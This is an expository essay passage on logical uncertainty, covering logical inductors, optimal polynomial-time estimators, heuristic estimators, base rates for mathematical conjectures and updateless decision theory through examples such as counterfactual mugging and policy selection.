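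The usual argument for conditioning uses a Dutch book made over time. If a bookmaker knows that someone will respond to learning B with a probability for A other than P(A given B), the bookmaker can guarantee a profit by combining bets made before and after B is learned. Demski points out that this assumes the bookmaker knows the response in advance. When a revision comes from reasoning that nobody has done yet, a bookmaker with no more computing power than the reasoner can't tell which way to bet. The bookmaker can still exploit probabilities that drift predictably or swing back and forth forever, but a logical inductor eventually avoids both.

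A Bayesian can reply that such revisions are conditioning on something the description left out, such as how the cloth looked. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in 1982 that a revision can be represented this way whenever the old distribution multiplicatively dominates the new one. For example, suppose a person's weights on two worlds change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2. If a new sentence E has probability 1 in the first world and 0.25 in the second, conditioning on E gives the first world 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 0.8.

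This reply works for the cloth but not so well for mathematics. An inductor's prices on a given day usually aren't coherent, so there may be no distribution to condition. The natural choice for E would be a sentence about tomorrow's prices, but a calculation determines those prices, and a prior coherent with PA already gives probability 1 to the correct result. Conditioning on E therefore changes nothing. The Bayesian could use a prior over worlds that violate PA, but if that prior is computable and respects truth tables, a troll can manipulate it and its log loss on the theorems is unbounded. Demski's argument therefore succeeds for reasoners with limited computing power. It shows that they may revise their probabilities by rules other than conditioning, but not which rule to use.

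### Permanent disagreement

Two logical inductors over PA can forever assign different probabilities to a sentence that PA neither proves nor disproves, such as C, the sentence "PA is consistent". For example, we can add a trader to an inductor's algorithm that always adjusts its holdings of C to 200 × (0.9 − p) shares when its price is p.

If the price ever fell to 0.8, this trader would hold 20 shares. It would have paid at most $17 for them, an average of 85 cents each, and would be at least $3 ahead in any world where C is true. The other traders' combined losses are always less than $2, so all the traders combined would be more than $1 ahead in some admitted world. But the algorithm always keeps their total gain below $1. At lower prices their total gain would exceed that limit by even more, so the price of C stays above 0.8 forever.

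The extra trader can lose only a limited amount, so the result is still a logical inductor. Changing the trader's target from 0.9 to 0.1 gives another logical inductor, whose price for C always stays below 0.2. Both satisfy the criterion, even though, since PA is consistent, the first inductor's Brier loss on C is always below 0.04 and the second's is always above 0.64.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that every pair of Solomonoff's predictors also disagrees forever on some sequences. But observations can at least show which predictor did better, while PA can never prove or disprove C.

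### Inexploitability and loss

In favourable conditions, a logical inductor's log loss does have a bound like that of a Bayesian mixture. Suppose an efficient program forecasts the sentences on a list, and the deductive process settles each one before the next comes up. Suppose also that the forecasts and the inductor's prices for these sentences all lie between 0.01 and 0.99. A trader that believes the forecasts can place bets that multiply its wealth by

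(forecast probability of the actual answer) / (market probability of the actual answer).

With a forecast of 0.8 and a price of 0.6, the trader's wealth grows by a third if the sentence is true and halves if it is false. After any number of sentences, the logarithm of the factor by which its wealth has grown is the inductor's total log loss minus the forecaster's. Since the trader can't make unlimited profits, there is an upper bound on how far the inductor's total loss can exceed the forecaster's.

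This bound may be far too high to be useful. A mixture's log loss can be kept within 100 bits of the loss of a forecaster with a 100-bit program, but the inductor's algorithm gives such a trader so little weight that the inductor's excess loss could be about 2^100 bits. And if the inductor gives even one true sentence a price of 0 on the day it comes up, its log loss is infinite. The logical induction criterion permits such prices on finitely many days.

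With prompt feedback, there is also a guarantee for Brier loss that doesn't require prices to stay away from 0 and 1. If the price is p, the forecast is q and the truth value is t, then

(p − t)² − (q − t)² = 2(p − q)(p − t) − (p − q)².

The first term on the right is an error, p − t, multiplied by a weight that a trader can compute. The theorem on prompt feedback implies that the average of this term approaches 0. The second term can only lower the inductor's loss, so in the long run the inductor's average Brier loss is no higher than the forecaster's. This result covers only efficient forecasters, and not, for example, a program with enough time to calculate every answer, which has no loss.

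Being hard to exploit can conflict with being accurate. A logical inductor's probability for "PA is inconsistent" cannot approach 0, so its Brier loss on that sentence cannot either. A reasoner that gave the sentence probability 0 every day would have no loss on it, but a trader could collect free shares in it forever. The shares will never pay out, but the trader still counts as exploiting the prices, because its holdings would grow in value without limit in models of PA where a nonstandard element codes a proof of 0 = 1.

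## Accuracy averaged over a distribution of problems

Logical induction covers every sentence of a formal language, but it puts no useful limit on how wrong the probability of a particular sentence can be on a particular day. An alternative is to study only a class of similar problems. A distribution specifies how likely each problem is to come up, and the aim is to find the quick program with the lowest average loss under that distribution.

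*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy 2016) starts with a bet. Someone sees the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. By the prime number theorem, about 6% of numbers of this size are prime. Checking that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 multiplies that figure by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, giving a little under one quarter, so betting that the number is prime looks good. The bet loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099. Since this number is either prime or not, "a little under one quarter" is the proportion of primes among numbers of about this size with no factor of 2, 3 or 5.

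MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, explains why accuracy has to be measured over a class of questions. For a single question, the most accurate program just prints the right answer, and such a program exists even if nobody knows which one it is. Over a class, a program's worst Brier loss is below 0.25 only if all its probabilities are on the correct side of one half, and then rounding them answers every question correctly. So if no quick program solves the problem exactly, no quick program has a better worst case than one that always gives probability one half. MacFie therefore compares programs by their average loss.

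### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Let f(x) be 1 if instance x has the property in question and 0 if it doesn't. For each size k, a distribution generates instances. An estimator is a program that takes k and x, runs in time polynomial in k, and outputs a probability that x has the property. Kosoy calls an estimator P optimal if, for every rival estimator Q,

average of (P − f)² ≤ average of (Q − f)² + ε(k),

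where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and every other 1/kᵈ. The definition needs this small term because a rival can always store the answers to finitely many instances. (The journal version, Kosoy and Appel (2020), has the same title.)

Suppose a hard yes-or-no property holds for 30% of instances, and no quick program can identify instances that are more likely to have it. Because Brier loss is strictly proper, the best single probability to give every instance is 0.3, with an average loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Now suppose a newly discovered feature is quick to check and splits the instances into two equally large groups, where the property holds for 50% and 10% of instances. An estimator that answers 0.5 in the first group and 0.1 in the second has losses of 0.25 and 0.09, which average to 0.17. Both estimators are well calibrated, so only the average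 loss shows that the new one is better. The new estimator is optimal if no quick program can do better within either group.

### Errors that no quick test can predict

The constant estimate 0.3 is too low by 0.2 in the 50% group and too high by 0.2 in the 10% group, and the feature identifies the group. Kosoy gives a second condition that uses tests to detect such errors. A test S is a quick program that takes the instance and the estimate and outputs a number, here between −1 and 1. For every test, the average of (P − f) × S must be negligible. If S is 1 in the 50% group and −1 in the 10% group, the average for the constant 0.3 is −0.2, so this estimator fails the condition.

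A test that correlates with the errors can also be used to reduce them. If the average of (P − f) × S is c, then replacing P with P − cS lowers the average loss by at least c². In the example, c is −0.2, so the replacement is 0.3 + 0.2S, which equals 0.5 in one group and 0.1 in the other. The loss falls by 0.04.

So if no rival beats P by more than ε, every test's average is within √ε of zero. However, the improved estimator has to contain a rough value of c, and c may change irregularly with k. Kosoy therefore allows programs some advice, a short string that depends on k but not on the instance. This string may be hard or even impossible to compute.

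The converse holds without advice. By the same algebra used to compare a logical inductor's Brier loss with a forecaster's, the average loss of any rival Q exceeds P's by the average of (Q − P)² plus twice the average of (Q − P)(P − f). Since Q − P is a test (up to a constant factor), the average of (Q − P)(P − f) is negligible if P passes every test. Q's loss is then lower than P's by at most a negligible amount.

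The estimates are nearly unique, by the same algebra. If P and Q both pass every test, neither has a noticeably lower loss than the other, so the average of (Q − P)² is negligible. In the example, any other estimator that passes every test must give probabilities close to 0.5 and 0.1 on almost all instances in the respective groups. Kosoy's uniqueness theorem assumes that instances longer than some polynomial in k are negligibly rare.

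### A hidden bit

Showing that an estimator is optimal requires showing that no quick program beats it, which usually depends on an unproved assumption. Kosoy's main example comes from cryptography. Let g be a one-to-one function that is quick to compute, and let b(x) be a bit that is quick to compute from x. Suppose that no quick program, given only g(x), can guess b(x) correctly noticeably more than half the time. The constant estimate 1/2 is then an optimal estimator of b(x) given g(x), even though g(x) determines b(x). If some quick estimator had a noticeably lower loss, a program could guess "1" with probability equal to the estimate and be right noticeably more than half the time. Such bits exist if some one-to-one functions are quick to compute but hard to invert, but nobody has proved that such functions exist.

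Optimal estimators approximately obey the laws of probability. If two properties never occur together, adding their estimates gives an estimate of the probability that one or the other occurs. For problems that are independent in a suitable sense, the estimates multiply. For example, if two unrelated hidden bits are each estimated to be 1 with probability one half, the estimate that both are 1 is one quarter.

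Conditional estimates can be meaningful even when the condition is false. Suppose we want the probability that an instance x has property A given that it has property B. If the optimal estimate for B never gets too close to zero, any two optimal conditional estimators nearly agree on average, even when the average includes instances that lack B. In logic, everything follows from a contradiction, but a reasoner who can't yet tell that an assumption is contradictory can still have definite probabilities conditional on it.

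### When an optimal estimator exists

Kosoy also proves that some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. The argument applies to digits of π if the only instance of size k is "the 10ᵏth digit of π is 7". One program always answers 0 and another always answers 1, and for each k one of them has no loss. An optimal estimator can do only negligibly worse than either program, so it must be almost exactly right for every large k. Presumably no program can do this in time polynomial in k. If so, no estimator is optimal, including the constant 0.1.

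The result changes if each size has many instances. Suppose an instance of size k is a random position between the 10ᵏth and 10ᵏ⁺¹th digits, and a tenth of those digits are 7s. Always answering 0.1 then has an average loss of 0.09, compared with 0.1 for always answering 0. Always answering 0.1 is optimal if no quick program can predict the digits better. A logical inductor can learn the probability 0.1 from one digit per size because its guarantees apply to averages over the whole sequence.

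Kosoy's two general existence theorems use a standard that averages the excess loss over different time allowances. It is more lenient than negligible error, so a problem counts as solved even if solving it takes slightly more than polynomial time.

If advice of logarithmic length is allowed, every problem has an optimal estimator, including problems that no program can solve. The advice is the best program up to a certain length for the given size and time limit. This theorem gives no method for finding the advice.

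The other theorem does give a method, for problems where a quick program can generate random instances together with their answers. The hidden bit is such a problem, since a program can choose x first and then compute both g(x) and b(x). The estimator generates a batch of solved instances, runs every short program on them, and uses the one with the lowest squared error on new instances. It needs advice only if the generator does. But a program counts as short only if its length in bits is at most about the logarithm of the time allowance. With a million steps per run, the search covers programs of up to 19 bits, and most useful programs are longer than that. There is also no obvious way to generate remote positions in π together with their digits except by calculating the digits.

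### Estimates that respond to arguments

Mathematicians often base an estimate on an incomplete argument and revise it when someone points out something new. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical program that would do this for any mathematical expression. It would take the expression and a list of arguments and return an estimate. It would not search for arguments, just as a proof checker doesn't search for proofs. It would treat parts of the expression as independent until an argument showed that they were related, and its estimates would stay within any bounds that the arguments proved.

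*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Each unknown digit counts as 4.5, so the initial estimate is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

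They argue that such an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Before it receives the proof about √101, its later estimate could be anything from 85.5 to 94.5, depending on the digit. The average of these possibilities is 90, the same as its current estimate. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a subset of Π. The requirement is then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

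A related requirement is that the estimator should not be able to predict the error in one estimate from its estimate of another quantity.

These requirements are attractive but hard to use. A program might satisfy the equation by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and giving them the required value as a special case, without improving its other estimates. The equation also applies only to expressions that contain the estimator's own code, so it is little help to someone trying to write that code.

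### Accuracy over a distribution of expressions

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a requirement that averages the errors over a distribution of expressions. Let X be a predictor, some quantity that is easy to compute from the expression Y. An estimator f is X-accurate if

average of (Y − f(Y)) × X = 0.

Equivalently, adding a multiple of X to f cannot lower the average squared error. This condition is like Kosoy's condition on tests, but covers only chosen predictors and requires the average to be exactly zero. In the 30% example, the constant 0.3 has zero average error, so it is accurate for the predictor X = 1, but it is not accurate for the feature that splits the instances into groups.

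Ideally, the estimator would be accurate for all the predictors that its arguments supply. Linear regression achieves this by finding the weighted sum of the predictors that has the lowest average squared error, but the weights can be very hard to compute.

Christiano and colleagues show this for the average product of n jointly normal random variables with mean zero. This average is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, so there are three terms for four variables and 654,729,075 for twenty. An argument might consist of adding up only some of the terms, chosen so that their sum is quick to compute.

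Suppose two arguments each cover 1,000 terms, and the variables' covariances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If the arguments share no terms, regression adds their results. If they share all their terms, it gives each a weight of one half, and if they share 500, it gives each a weight of two thirds. The right weights therefore depend on the overlap, and computing the overlap is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no quick method can compute the weights in general. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other quick way of combining the arguments is exactly accurate, but they have a quick randomised method that is approximately accurate when the arguments don't overlap too much.

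Their other case is the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. Regression on three simple predictors is accurate for all three, but it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix whose entries are all positive, when the permanent must be positive too. A natural alternative avoids this mistake but is not accurate for the predictors. Replacing the regression's impossible negative estimates with zero would reduce their error, but could make the estimator inaccurate for the predictors. Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy over a distribution is unlikely to be the right way to make an estimator's errors unpredictable.

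### Choosing the distribution

Average accuracy depends on the distribution of problems, just as expected accuracy depends on a weighting of worlds. A mathematician wondering about one conjecture usually has no given distribution, and the conjecture belongs to many classes of problems. MacFie therefore doubts that a probability assigned to a single conjecture can be fully objective. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted that a paper around 2100 would announce that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999, but readers who placed the conjecture in different classes might not accept that number.

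The choice of distribution matters less than it seems for optimal estimators. Kosoy proves that, given enough advice, an optimal estimator remains optimal when a quick program changes the weights of the instances. In the 30% example, if 90% of the instances come from the 50% group, the overall rate rises to 46%, but 0.5 and 0.1 are still the best available probabilities.

The guarantee gets weaker as the new distribution concentrates on rarer instances, because errors on those instances had little effect on the original average. It can also fail if the selection of instances depends on the answers in a way that no quick program can reproduce. For example, if someone removes nine tenths of the instances without the property, the proportion with the property in the 10% group rises to about 53%.

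### Base rates for conjectures

An open conjecture could be classed with the conjectures that mathematicians publish. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, took a random sample of these. They started with 3,030 conjectures from recent preprints that a language model had labelled as open. They removed those from papers not classified primarily as mathematics, and those that a second check showed weren't open, which left 1,924. They drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate.

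Three OpenAI models tried to prove or refute the conjectures, with each later model receiving only those still unresolved.

| Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed proofs | Proposed counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | | 55 | 70 |

The models proposed proofs for 27.5% of the sample and counterexamples for 35%, and left 37.5% unresolved. Jenne and colleagues had each answer reviewed by a fresh copy of the model that produced it, not by experts. 84% of the answers passed, but the copy could share the original's mistakes. They warn against treating the counts as rates of newly solved problems.

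Even if every proposed answer is correct, the share of true conjectures in the sample could be anywhere from 27.5% to 65%, depending on how many of the unresolved ones are true. Proofs make up 44% of the proposed answers, but 0.44 is a good base rate only if the unresolved conjectures resemble the others. The table gives some reason to doubt that they do. Proofs outnumbered counterexamples only in the last round, among the conjectures that had gone unresolved longest, though the numbers are small and that round used a different model. If all the unresolved conjectures are true, giving every conjecture a probability of 0.44 has an average Brier loss of about 0.27, which is worse than giving every conjecture a probability of one half.

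Many of the counterexamples may also be cases that the conjectures were meant to exclude. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single vertex. The reviewing model often judged it plausible that such cases were meant to be excluded. Published statements may therefore be false as written much more often than the intended conjectures are false. Nine of the proposed proofs were for conjectures that later preprints had already settled.

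The sample is also weak evidence about famous conjectures, because conjectures that are easy to settle don't stay open for long. Suppose 40% of new conjectures are true, and mathematicians soon prove 30% of the true ones and refute 80% of the false ones. Then 70% of those still open are true. A base rate for Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, would have to come from conjectures that were settled after staying open about as long, and there are few of those.

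## Whether to act on the prior or on the updated beliefs

People usually act on their latest probabilities. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov (2009) describes a case where a reasoner seems to do better by acting on the probability it had before it learned the answer to a logical question.

A very good predictor of others' choices calculates a remote digit of π. If the digit is even, the predictor says so and asks the reasoner for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the reasoner $10,000, but only if the reasoner would have handed over the $100 on hearing that the digit was even. The reasoner knows these rules but can't calculate the digit beforehand. The digit turns out to be even, and the predictor asks for the $100.

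Before the announcement, the reasoner gives each outcome a probability of one half. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the announcement, paying costs $100 and brings nothing.

A policy specifies an action for each thing the reasoner might learn. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe choosing policies as one of two recent insights into decision theory. A reasoner is called updateless if it always follows the policy that looked best under an early prior.

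### The argument for paying

Before the announcement, the reasoner would have signed a binding contract to pay, because the contract was worth $4,950. If it refuses to pay without a contract, it disagrees with its earlier self, which would have rewritten its decision rule if it could. A commenter on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) concludes that theories with this defect are a waste of time, because a reasoner able to change its own rules would soon abandon them.

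Paying also seems better when judged by the actual digits of π. Of the first 100 decimals, 49 are odd and 51 are even. If the predictor made the offer once for each, a reasoner with a policy of paying would gain 49 × $10,000 and lose 51 × $100, for a net gain of $484,900. A reasoner that always refused would get nothing. These digits are easy to calculate, but nobody expects the split between odd and even to be very different among remote digits.

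### The outcome that was never possible

Unlike the result of a coin flip, a digit of π could not have been different. A prior coherent with PA gives the true answer probability 1, so under that prior the policy of paying was always worth −$100. *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that in problems of this kind the gains go to other possible selves that the reasoner no longer believes in. If the question is about a digit of π, those selves could not have existed.

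A defender of paying can answer that no limited reasoner has the coherent prior, and that the contract was good given what the reasoner knew. But it is hard to say how far this defence extends. According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a reasoner that never revises its logical prior must keep paying even when the answer looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

It is also unclear what the predictor is predicting. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the reasoner would do after learning that it is even. A commenter on the same post objects that a reasoner who checked the digit would find that it is odd. Nesov's predictor avoids this problem by altering a copy of the reasoner's program, replacing the result of the digit calculation with "even" and running the rest. This makes sense if a single calculation supplies the answer, but much less sense for 2 +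 2 = 4, which is involved in almost everything the program does.

If the predictor instead gives the copy a false announcement but leaves its calculations alone, a reasoner that can check the digit does best by refusing when the digit is even and paying when it hears "even" but calculates that the digit is odd. Refusing saves the $100 when the digit is even. When the digit is odd, the copy will find this out and pay, which earns the reasoner the $10,000. This policy is worth $5,000, slightly more than paying every time.

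The argument for paying is strongest in a version that avoids false announcements and altered programs. Suppose that, before anyone can calculate the digit, the predictor estimates the probability that the reasoner will pay if the digit is even, and sets the reward at $10,000 times that probability. Once everyone has calculated the digit, the predictor pays the reward if the digit is odd and asks for $100 if it is even. If the digit is odd, a reasoner known to pay gets nearly $10,000, while one known to refuse gets nothing.

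This version shows that the reasoner should want to commit in advance to paying. It doesn't show that a reasoner that made no such commitment, and now knows the digit is even, still has anything to gain by paying. Such a reasoner will pay if it values agreement with its earlier self, but not if it cares only about outcomes it still thinks possible.

The reasoner must also consider how the predictor chose the question. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a commenter imagines a predictor that searches for complicated false statements and asks for money because each one is false. A reasoner that pays such a predictor always loses. If s is the probability that the predictor asks only about digits it already knows to be even, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 − $5,050s. This is positive until s reaches about 98%, so mild suspicion is no reason to refuse at these stakes. If the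 reward were $120, the policy would be worth only $10 when s is zero, and nothing when s is one in eleven.

### A bad prior that evidence cannot correct

The effects of a bad prior on prediction can fade. If prior A gives each digit of π a 0.1 probability of being 7 and prior B gives it a 0.5 probability, an equal mixture of the two soon predicts the digits almost as well as A alone.

Now suppose the predictor asks for $100 whenever a digit is not 7 and pays $300 whenever it is, again only to a reasoner whose policy is to pay. That policy is worth $100 per digit under B and −$60 under A. A reasoner that chooses its policy with B will pay every time. Over the first 100 decimals, which contain eight 7s, it gains $2,400 and loses $9,200. It can see that 7s are rare, but B treats the digits as independent, so under B the digits seen so far are no reason to change the policy.

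An updateless reasoner doesn't have to ignore evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), describes learning as reacting to new information the way one's past self would want. A reasoner that starts with the equal mixture can adopt a policy of paying only while its probability that the next digit is a 7 is above one quarter, the break-even point. It pays on the first digit, where the probability is 0.3. That digit is a 1, which lowers the probability for the second digit to about 0.24, so the reasoner stops paying. It loses $100 in total, compared with $6,800 for the reasoner that used B.

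This works because the earlier digits are the same whether or not the next one is a 7. A reasoner can safely update on anything the predictor holds fixed across the outcomes. But the early prior has to determine how each piece of evidence will affect the policy. If it does this incorrectly, as B does, later evidence can correct the reasoner's predictions without correcting its actions.

### How long to compute before fixing the prior

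*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) says that a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the answer, should agree to pay, and contrasts it with a "smart" agent. A "stupid" agent that keeps computing becomes a "smart" one, so it has to decide when to fix the prior it will act on.

Demski uses prime numbers to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if a certain number near 10^100 is composite, and would have paid $10,000 if it were prime. The number is composite but has no small factors.

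| What the reasoner has worked out | Probability that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It is odd | 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | 1 in 77 | $32 |
| It is also not divisible by 5 | 1 in 61 | $64 |
| It is composite | 0 | −$100 |

A reasoner will refuse to pay if it fixes its prior in either of the first two rows or in the last, and will pay if it fixes it in the third or fourth. Those middle rows seem the best place to stop, since they use facts that hold whether the number is prime or composite. But the reasoner can't know beforehand which checks will leave the question open, since even dividing by 3 might have settled it.

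Another commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that this problem is fundamental, because a reasoner too weak to prove the answer is also too weak to prove that the answer is hard to find. It therefore can't rule out that the next short calculation will reveal the answer. Demski replies that the reasoner could guess that a question is hard from experience or from assumptions used in cryptography. That seems right, since people make such guesses about distant digits of π, but the reasoner needs some experience first, and acquiring it takes computing time.

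Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) argues that thinking longer is itself a kind of updating. A reasoner that chooses a policy after very little thought has to rely on poor probabilities. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about these early probabilities, and an inductor's early prices can be arbitrary. Ideally, the early probabilities would reflect everything that later calculation might reveal, but Demski knows of no prior that does this.

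Withholding the axioms of arithmetic doesn't produce a suitably ignorant prior either. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers an inductor without the axioms of PA. After seeing enough early digits of π, a powerful inductor of this kind still gives good probabilities for later ones, because a short program prints the digits. The bet requires uncertainty about the result of a calculation, whereas withholding the axioms makes the inductor uncertain about which theory applies.

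### Letting an early stage choose

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes using two stages of the same logical inductor. To act at stage n, the reasoner first runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, f(n). The reasoner uses the prices at that stage to estimate the payoff of each policy on a list, and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Each policy is a program that takes the stage-n prices and outputs an action. The reasoner then runs the inductor to stage n and follows the chosen policy.

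If the digit is too hard to calculate at stage f(n), and the prices there are sensible, the reasoner chooses at that stage to pay. It will then pay even if it has found by stage n that the digit is even. A policy chosen early can still use later knowledge in some cases. For an ordinary bet on the digit, the reasoner can choose at stage f(n) to bet according to the stage-n prices.

The list of policies has to grow slowly. When a reasoner picks the highest of many rough estimates, that estimate is probably too high. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can profit by betting that the top policies are overrated, and those bets correct the prices.

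The method has stronger support in cases where it benefits the reasoner in its actual situation. Suppose a small sum lies in plain view, and a predictor puts a larger sum in a closed box if it is at least 95% confident that the reasoner will take only the box. The predictor can run the inductor beyond stage f(n), but not as far as stage n. A reasoner that acts on its latest beliefs can calculate what the predictor has done, and will then take both sums whatever it finds. The predictor expects this and leaves the box empty. If the reasoner instead uses its beliefs at stage f(n) to choose the policy of taking only the box, the predictor can reproduce that choice and fills the box. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates such cases from the bet on a digit because the gain doesn't go to a version of itself that the reasoner has ruled out.

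Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. If f grows more slowly, the reasoner pays in more of the bets on digits, but it has to choose its policies using worse prices. For example, if the price of "the digit is odd" is 0 at stage f(n), the reasoner will choose a policy of refusing to pay.

At the early stage, the reasoner also has to hand control to a program whose reasoning it can't follow, and it can't easily judge whether that program will serve its aims. In the bet on a coin, it can list both results and choose an action for each, but it can't do this for everything it might later prove, because its later stages will use mathematics it doesn't yet know.

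*Predictable Exploration*, which describes an earlier form of the method, suggests a chain of stages in which each stage decides how the next will decide, though some stage still has to come first. In a comment on Demski's post, Soto says that adding stages gives more protection against learning too much but leaves the first choice to a stage with sillier beliefs.

### Which knowledge to act on

Soto argues that the conflict between learning and keeping to an early policy has no general solution. A reasoner that knew it would face one quiz question about the digit and one bet like Nesov's could plan to use its knowledge in the quiz and ignore it in the bet. But a reasoner usually doesn't know what situations to expect. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't solve the problem, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

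The conflict gets worse when several reasoners choose policies in this way. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who thinks about the other's plans may discover that the other won't swerve, and will then have to swerve instead. A driver whose early prior is that the other will probably swerve may therefore prefer to commit to going straight before thinking further. If both do this, they crash. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* calls this contest "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

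In his comment, Yudkowsky objects that an updateless reasoner never needs to avoid information, since it can always respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees but says the problem remains, because the past self had to decide which information should affect its actions, and reasoners with different priors may choose policies that clash. This answer is convincing for the game of chicken, where both drivers can follow the best policy under their own priors and still crash.

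Another commenter on Soto's post proposes a compromise in which the reasoner acts on its early prior about observations but on its latest beliefs about calculations. It would pay after a coin toss and refuse after calculating a digit of π. This rule never discourages thinking. The reasoner gives up the $4,950 in Nesov's bet, though it could still sign a contract to pay if it saw the offer coming. In 2019 Demski leaned toward the same view, but he was uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently and doubted that they could be cleanly separated.

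Soto raises the same doubt about the compromise, and Nesov's example supports it. The reasoner in that example hears the digit from the predictor instead of calculating it. It has therefore learned the result of a calculation by observation, and the rule doesn't settle whether it should pay.
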